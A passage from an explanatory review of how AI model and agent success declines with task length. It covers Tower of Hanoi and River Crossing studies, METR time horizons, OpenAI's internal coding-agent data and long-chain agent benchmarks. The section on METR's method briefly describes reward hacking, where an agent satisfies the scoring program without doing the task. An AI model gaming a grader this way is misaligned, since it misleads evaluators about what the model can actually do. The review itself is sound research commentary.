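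This objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the tests with more than 12 disks. But it does not explain the collapse, because most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in a revised version and argues instead that the models choose to stop early. One model, for example, broke off its list, writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

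In the Apple experiments, the first wrong move at eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list should still be correct. Deliberate abbreviation may explain some failures, and perhaps some of the shorter reasoning, but it can't explain illegal moves so early in the list.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

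That makes the output limit an unlikely culprit. It says less about their own explanation, an intrinsic weakness on structurally complex puzzles. Under the geometric baseline, splitting a task leaves its total risk unchanged, so compounding errors would survive this test as well. They also ran only 10 trials per setting and compared Gemini with accuracies for Claude and DeepSeek that they had estimated from Apple's plots. Without a run in which Gemini wrote the whole solution at once, we can't tell whether splitting the task helped it. (Splitting can go much further when a system also votes on each move: the one in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed 20 disks, just over a million moves.)

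### Crossings that nobody can make

Lawsen's second objection is correct. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original experiment included such puzzles and counted the models as failing them. Shojaee and colleagues have removed these puzzles. They point out that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

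Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results when they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can need almost 200 crossings. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The large puzzle is easy because a boat for four can carry two pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the same trip repeats until everyone is over. Each actor is always with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences work, and the solver has to search for one. A plot of success against the number of pairs therefore mixes long but easy puzzles with difficult ones, and its horizontal axis does not measure task length.

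The same problem affects comparisons between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at the 11-move River Crossing, typically around the fourth move. If half of its attempts had gone wrong by then, the error rate would be about 16% per move, which is too high to be explained by occasional slips in an otherwise sound procedure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

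### Writing the program instead of the moves

For the third objection, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm success rate, but the result is believable because the recursive program is a standard textbook exercise.

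Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. But in their own Tower of Hanoi tests, the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the recursive algorithm, which also suggests that they didn't fail because they lacked a method.

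They repeated this test on Checker Jumping, to answer the criticism that the models had already memorized the Hanoi algorithm, and again found no benefit. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pseudocode they supplied tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

The two sides largely agree on the facts about the Tower of Hanoi. The models could state the procedure but could not carry it out for several hundred moves without code. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Writing a program reduces a task of 32,767 moves to a few lines. This is often sensible, but it doesn't make the model more reliable at long tasks that no short program can replace.

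### How much do compounding errors explain?

As the first section showed, a constant error rate of 0.1% per move would by itself cut the success rate from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve, so we should expect some apparent collapse.

DeepSeek-R1's results near its collapse fit this account. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. Setting p²⁵⁵ equal to 0.182 gives an error rate of 0.67% per move. At that rate, R1 would solve 3% of its attempts at nine disks, or fewer than one in 25, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

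Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain this way. It was nearly perfect at five disks (31 moves) and had collapsed by eight (255 moves). If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the baseline predicts 66% at eight disks. Even 80% success at five disks would imply 16% at eight. Success above 90% at 31 moves and below 10% at 255 gives a 90-to-10 ratio of at most about 8, well under the baseline's 22. By that measure Claude had a reliability cliff, though the figure is rough because Shojaee and colleagues published their accuracies mostly as plots.

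The position of the first mistake suggests that Claude's error rate per move is higher at eight disks than at five, even during the early moves, before much history has built up in its context. If half of the attempts at eight disks had failed by move 45, the error rate would be about 1.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would solve only 62% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved them almost every time. The error rate doesn't rise steadily with size, though. Claude got through more than 100 moves at ten disks and fewer than 50 at twelve.

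Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. A language model normally draws each token at random from its computed probabilities, but at "temperature zero" it always takes the most likely one. R1 still collapsed at eight disks at temperature zero. But there is only one eight-disk puzzle, and without sampling a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeated attempts add little information. Since R1 already failed more than 80% of the time at eight disks with sampling, what is effectively one more failure without it is weak evidence against compounding errors.

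Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, changing the number of moves while keeping the puzzle the same. They asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Their prompt included a rule for choosing the disk, which was to write the move number in binary and find the position of the lowest digit that is 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its lowest 1 in the third place from the right, so the third disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all still collapsed as c grew, so models can collapse even when the number of disks is fixed and the prompt gives them a method.

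Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to many small errors in attention that add up until they cross a threshold. Suppose the accumulated error can point in q independent directions, and that its typical size grows in proportion to c. When q is 2, accuracy is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. This curve stays flat near 100% and then drops. Its 90-to-10 ratio is about 4.7. The ratio is about 13 when q is 1, and gets smaller as q increases. On a task of repeated multiplication and addition, the fitted values of q imply ratios of about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.5 for R1 and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A formula with independent errors at a constant rate fitted their data poorly.

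The tests used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including Dziri and colleagues' list problem and a form of long multiplication. The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula worked when the prompt imposed a fixed procedure.

The good fits are stronger evidence for a cliff than for its proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure the errors in attention directly, and a version of the formula in which those errors are uncorrelated fitted about as well. Their account also does not address why models in Apple's experiments wrote less reasoning as puzzles got harder, which compounding errors would not explain.

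### Nine puzzles and newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues published a broader test, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They kept three of Apple's puzzles, leaving out Blocks World, and added six: Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, water jugs, letter arithmetic such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, and Boolean satisfiability (finding true and false values that meet a list of logical conditions). The six models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all newer than the models in Apple's study. Programs checked every answer.

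The puzzles came in five or six levels of difficulty. Most models did well on the first two levels, became erratic on the third and fourth, and mostly failed after that. The average success rate fell fastest between levels three and four. Utsho and colleagues call this pattern "phase-transition-like", meaning that performance is stable and then drops rapidly at a threshold that depends on the task.

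The collapse thresholds varied widely by model and puzzle. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct. It solved the satisfiability problems through level six but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level four, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube but collapsed early on several other tasks. Almost every model failed Sudoku at every level. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on the harder levels.

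Utsho and colleagues write that their results "do not imply that LRMs 'stop reasoning' at high complexity" (LRMs are large reasoning models), only that the process becomes unreliable. They also acknowledge that their complexity levels are coarse, that finer ones might show a more gradual decline, and that other prompts might move the thresholds.

The study defines the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but every declining curve has such a point, including the geometric baseline. The levels also have no common unit of length, so a large gap between levels three and four could create an abrupt drop. The study's formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies that accuracy drops sharply as disks are added even when a model follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. This conflicts with the starting hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning would fail gradually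 and pattern matching abruptly. The study is good evidence that newer models still failed on larger puzzles, but it can't show whether they failed faster than compounding errors predict.

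## How does success fall with length in software work?

The puzzle experiments measured size in disks, pairs or levels of difficulty, which don't apply to ordinary work. Counting lines of code doesn't help much either, since an engineer can spend a day looking for a bug and then fix it by changing one character. METR, a non-profit research group, uses the engineer's time instead. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed describing each model by its 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

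### From timed engineers to a horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can, and a program scores the result. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. It drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of all n times), so that one very slow person can't dominate. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

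According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run the model in a scaffold six independent times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. They then check for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore any runs where they find it.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. If t is a task's human time and p is the chance that the model completes it, the formula is

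ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds drops each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds halve with each doubling of length (β is then ln 2, or about 0.69). The whole curve follows:

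| Human time | Odds of success | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 18 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The 90-to-10 ratio of this curve is 81, so it falls far more gently than the geometric baseline, whose ratio is 22. A ratio of 22 would require a β of about 1, which means that the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 with each doubling of task length. For any model, the ratio equals (50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)^3.17, and METR publishes both horizons. A fitted curve counts as a reliability cliff only if its 80% horizon is more than about 38% of its 50% horizon.

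Such a ratio depends heavily on the formula, though. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top cannot bend separately from its bottom. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, pointed out in a January 2026 post for METR that improvement on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the whole curve has to tilt. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says METR has too few tasks to fit one.

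### Labour replaced, not hours of running

Kwa defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, so a two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of an agent working alone. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

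METR compares the people it timed to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and says that someone who already knew the code would often need less time. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced team member does in a day.

METR also counts a task as long only if it is hard to divide, like debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. By this definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Some of the tests in earlier sections would hardly count as long. Replacing each letter in a list with the next letter of the alphabet is easy to divide, for example, but the models' success at it still dropped abruptly.

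### Always or never

Like GPT-4o in the simulated shop, GPT-5 failed persistently on some of METR's tasks and only occasionally on others. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each run of those tasks had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across METR's whole dataset. A fit close to METR's that treats every run as independent predicts unanimous results in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but 83% are unanimous.

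This makes it hard to explain the software curve as the result of small random errors adding up. Random errors would make a model fail some runs of a task and pass others. Near GPT-5's horizon, success fell with length largely because the longer tasks included more that GPT-5 could not do at all. Compounding errors might still contribute to the curve, since some long tasks may have so many chances for error that a model almost never completes them. A later section describes attempts to separate these possibilities with survival analysis, since average success rates are not enough.

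### From four minutes to about 12 hours

When METR first published the method in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. These are some of the estimates for models before and since:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – |
| o3 | 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
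| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR changed its tasks along the way, so small differences between rows mean little. The intervals are a bigger problem. Cotra (2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses.

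The shortage of tasks was worse at the start. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post, examines why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours. That band contained only six tasks. Most came from hacking contests, and AI companies had reason to be cautious about training models to hack. A plot of success by band would have shown a cliff at two hours, but it might have been due entirely to those six tasks.

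In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and of older models' by less. It also reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis as models approached the limit of what the suite could measure. By May, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

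METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The Newsroom America article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, while Kwa in January put the long-run doubling time at six or seven months.

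Models are weaker when a task calls for judgment. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizons in the table are weak evidence about such tasks because they come from work where a program can check the answer. Companies can also train models most easily on that kind of work, using reinforcement learning.

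### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it fails for tasks of medium length.

They borrowed from item-response theory, the statistics behind school tests, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Their simpler version replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f:

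ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

Each model has its own α, but all 26 share β and f. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Because the models share f, data from all of them help determine its shape. The second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty, and it accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

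The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere, f is close to a straight line. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group using curves fitted to the other four. Both versions of their bent curve predicted better than a straight-line fit on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, whose estimated horizons changed substantially. For the strongest models, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide. Results for individual models are mostly too noisy to distinguish the two, so the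 evidence for a bend comes from pooling them.

For those mid-range models, success falls as tasks lengthen to a couple of minutes, levels off, and starts falling again after about half an hour. A logistic curve slopes through this plateau and is slightly off on both sides. The plateau also undermines the 90-to-10 ratio as a test, because any model whose success falls to 90% on tasks shorter than 2 minutes and to 10% only on tasks longer than 30 minutes has a ratio of at least 15, however steeply its success drops on either side of the plateau.

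Nguyen and Fithian do not claim to know why the stretch is flat. METR drew the suite's short tasks mostly from one source and its longer ones from others, so the flatness may come as much from the choice of tasks as from the nature of software work. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. The curve could flatten again or suddenly steepen for tasks longer than a day, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal it.

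When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it back into human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published trend. This supports METR's ranking of models and its finding of steady growth, even if some of its horizons are inaccurate as measures of human time.

### How good are the human times?

The horizontal axis has errors of its own. METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, though it often rests on a handful of attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation in November 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

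- Confidence intervals became 14% wider.
- If every human time were off in the same direction by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.
- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%.

The last result makes sense because if someone gives up after five hours, the task takes *them* longer than five hours. Kwa explains that METR left out such attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

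ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and newer models' horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Kwa reports a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated task times could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks were never timed with humans.

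Errors that multiply every recorded time by the same factor shift the success curve sideways without changing the 90-to-10 ratio, but random errors flatten the curve. A model with the sharpest possible cliff would complete every task with a true length under one hour and fail every longer one. If the recorded times scatter around the true ones by a typical factor of 2.3, some tasks recorded as 40 minutes really take 90, and the model fails them. Assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the measured ratio would be about 8 instead of 1. Averaging several people's times for each task reduces the effect, but the longest tasks have times from the fewest people. Software success curves based on these times will therefore tend to look more gradual than the models' actual decline.

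### What researchers hand over at OpenAI

Benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, but OpenAI has also published data on the ordinary requests its own researchers make of coding agents. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The success rate rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

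(In its coverage, Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". The hours are an estimate of human effort, and the agents may have needed much less.)

In November the company followed up with a second post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two bands:

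| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Typical length doubles from the first band to the second, so under the geometric baseline the second band's success rate should be the square of the first's. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of tasks in the first band and 13% in the second, where the baseline predicts about 5%. In October, they succeeded on 46% and 35%, where the baseline predicts 21% for the second band. Success in real use therefore falls more slowly than it would if errors compounded at a constant rate, and there is nothing resembling a cliff in these two bands.

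That may have as much to do with the researchers as with the agents. People learn which long jobs they can safely delegate and do the others themselves, which raises the success rate for long jobs. OpenAI warns that delegation habits may have changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the improvement could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. The bands also mix easy and difficult work, so the overall success rate can fall slowly with length even if it falls sharply at each level of difficulty.

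Success rates are well below what METR's horizons might suggest. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. The curve is unreliable because it rests on only two points, and the 80% estimate lies well outside their range.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI for comparable models, and 41 times longer than those inside Google. The OpenAI figures imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

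The exact multiples deserve little weight. Naam compared the company data with METR-style horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than with METR's own measurements. OpenAI also gave an agent no credit if anyone stepped in, even to clarify a vague request. Still, METR's own work would suggest a gap in this direction. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met its standard for an employee.

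### The size of a job and the kind of work

Success in OpenAI's data also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October 2026, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. This difference of 54 percentage points is much larger than the 11-point difference between the two length bands in October.

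Price is another rough measure of a job's size, because it ought to reflect the hours the job takes. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance programming jobs that clients paid for. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and the models' success rate on these jobs, and says "I still don't know why this is." Price would therefore not have helped someone decide which of the jobs to give an agent. Clients may pay extra for urgency or for rare skills that a model happens to have, which could explain the result.

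Outside software, the time a task takes humans can predict model success less well or not at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend its method to questions about videos, where human time predicted little, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of paid work. Where the method does apply, horizons still vary widely. Kwa estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

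A gentle slope in a pooled curve is weak evidence that success declines gently within any one kind of work. Suppose an agent always succeeds at monitoring tasks of up to eight hours, data analysis tasks of up to three hours, and serving code tasks of up to 40 minutes, and always fails at longer ones. If enough other kinds of work had cutoffs in between, the pooled curve would decline smoothly.

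## What happens to agents over long chains of dependent actions?

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require very different numbers of actions from an agent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found that document work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. The number of actions an agent takes is closer to the n in the geometric baseline than the number of hours a person would need.

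### Following a hidden chain

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task with a set number of dependent steps. In the one most like real agent work, the agent has to reach a node that lies a fixed number of links along a hidden chain. Inspecting a node with a tool reveals the next one, so the agent can't plan the route in advance. Seven of the models always succeeded with two links:

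| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Of the other two, Llama 3.2 1B failed at every length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better with four links (53%) than with two (20%) before dropping to zero at eight. Such oddities are partly noise, since every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth and so probably comes from only 15 attempts. That would make about 540 attempts at this task, out of 10,664 in the whole study.

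Mittal concludes that agents "rot geometrically", at a rate set by a single per-step reliability. A geometric curve fitted better than a threshold or a straight line in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But each curve has at most five lengths, too few to distinguish the shapes well, and the hidden-chain results fall much faster than the baseline. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so the baseline predicts 76% with sixteen, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B all dropped from above 90% to below 10% within a fourfold increase in length, so their measured 90-to-10 ratios are 4 or less. Each length had only 15 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain all of these results.

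In the other three tasks, the agent received one instruction per turn, for up to 32 turns. The tasks were to keep several account balances up to date, track one variable among distractions, and apply a series of edits to a short string. Success fell most slowly in variable tracking and fastest in string editing, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it.

Mittal also tested whether success falls because of the number of steps or the length of the context. One version of these tasks kept the full history, another kept only a recent window plus a summary of the current state, and a third put all the instructions in a single message. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the window and 0.40 with the single message. Mittal infers that the number of steps matters and context length doesn't. The result is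 a good reason not to cut an agent's history to save money, but it doesn't show that long contexts are harmless, because the shorter history may have lacked information that the agent still needed.

A slope of 0.44 would imply a 90-to-10 ratio of about 1,000, a much more gradual decline than any in the table above. Pooling different models and tasks produces a long tail, as with the arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues.

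### Accuracy within a run

In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal takes this as evidence that the hazard rate rises, which would contradict the geometric law. But these averages seem to include steps taken after the first error, and Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from one. An agent that never recovers gets a growing share of steps wrong even if its risk of a first error stays the same. With a constant 3% risk and no recovery, for example, it would be right on 85% of the first ten steps of a 30-step task and 46% of the last ten. Self-conditioning could also make the later steps worse, but the two averages aren't enough to tell whether it did.

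Some failures had more to do with the interface than with reasoning. In 21% of runs, the agent at least once wrote output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks.

Mittal's forecasts for real work are hard to use. Mittal starts from an average per-step reliability of 61% and forecasts 42% success for 8 steps and 24% for 100 steps. But an agent with 61% reliability at every step would finish 8 steps about 2% of the time (0.61^8) and would have practically no chance of finishing 100. Mittal may have made a separate forecast for each model and task and then averaged them, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average.

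### How can software horizons be so long?

Failure within sixteen steps seems to conflict with METR's 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but part of the difference is that Mittal's nine models are mostly small or from 2024. METR put GPT-4, an earlier-generation model, at four minutes. A person could probably follow a chain of sixteen links in a few minutes too, so these models fail at about the length one would expect when tasks are measured by how long they take a person.

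The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can detect its mistakes. A software agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault, so it can recover from a wrong step. An agent that follows the wrong link, or miscounts the links, may get no sign of its error. Sixteen unchecked steps can therefore be riskier than several hundred steps with tests along the way.

### Four classes of task length

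Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four classes by how long they take a human, and ran each model on each task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs. They report that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer.

Their test treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. The table adds very long tasks, counted as eight times as long. The measured rates are averages over the ten models in the simpler scaffold. One set of predictions raises the average short-task success rate, 76.3%, to the second, fourth or eighth power to match the task length. The other does this for each model separately and then averages the results, which is fairer because the models differ so much.

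| Class | Human time | Measured success | Baseline from the average | Baseline model by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Up to 5 minutes | 76% | – | – |
| Medium | 5–30 minutes | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| Long | 30–120 minutes | 51% | 34% | 46% |
| Very long | Over 2 hours | 52% | 11% | 29% |

On average, success falls more slowly than the baseline predicts, and it stops falling after the third class. The gap between observed and predicted success would be wider with realistic task lengths, since the shortest "long" task takes six times as long as the longest "short" one.

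Khanal and colleagues base their claim on two models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted by the baseline, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 29%. Llama 3.3 70B was also clearly below the baseline on medium tasks. But on long tasks only Qwen3 30B was clearly below it, and on very long tasks all ten models were above it. Qwen3 30B also did better on very long tasks (34%) than on long ones. A steep drop that then levels off may simply reflect which tasks ended up in which length class.

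The kind of work mattered more than the class. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks, and this score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones for software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. The scaffold may also have caused some of the decline, because it stopped a run after a fixed number of steps or 120,000 tokens of input, and long tasks are more likely to reach those limits.

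The supposedly faster fall has been attributed to correlated errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But this kind of correlation would usually make the fall slower, because if the average error rate stays the same and errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs are error-free. Khanal and colleagues also point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. This suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start, rather than that problems built up along the way.

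For the four best models, results varied 2.4 to 2.6 times as much between longer tasks as between shorter ones. Khanal and colleagues call this increase a signature of capability, but it follows mostly from how variance is calculated. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%, so it more than doubles when DeepSeek V3's success rate drops from 93% to 83%. Weaker models start closer to 50% or below it, so their variance has less room to increase.

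### Measuring when an agent becomes disordered

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the moment when an agent stops working sensibly, which they call a meltdown. Their measure looks at the last five tool calls. If pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i, the entropy of the calls is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

The entropy of five tool calls is zero when they all use the same tool and 2.32 bits when each uses a different one. A meltdown begins at the first step where entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set the 1.711-bit threshold using 1,590 runs of short tasks.

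By this measure, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its runs on very long tasks, typically around step 17, and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. The rate for the other eight models was between 0 and 4%. The two models with the highest rates also completed the most work on these tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models trying more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in a meltdown.

A simpler explanation is that the measure detects variety in tool use. Five calls spread across three tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, so exceeding the threshold takes at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test would exceed the threshold, although that is a normal way to fix a bug. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero and would not be flagged, even though Khanal and colleagues include such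 loops in their description of a meltdown.

### Sudden drops in four settings

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, compared agents in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They collected more than 3,100 runs and plotted success for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task count as longer. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 has a length of eight.

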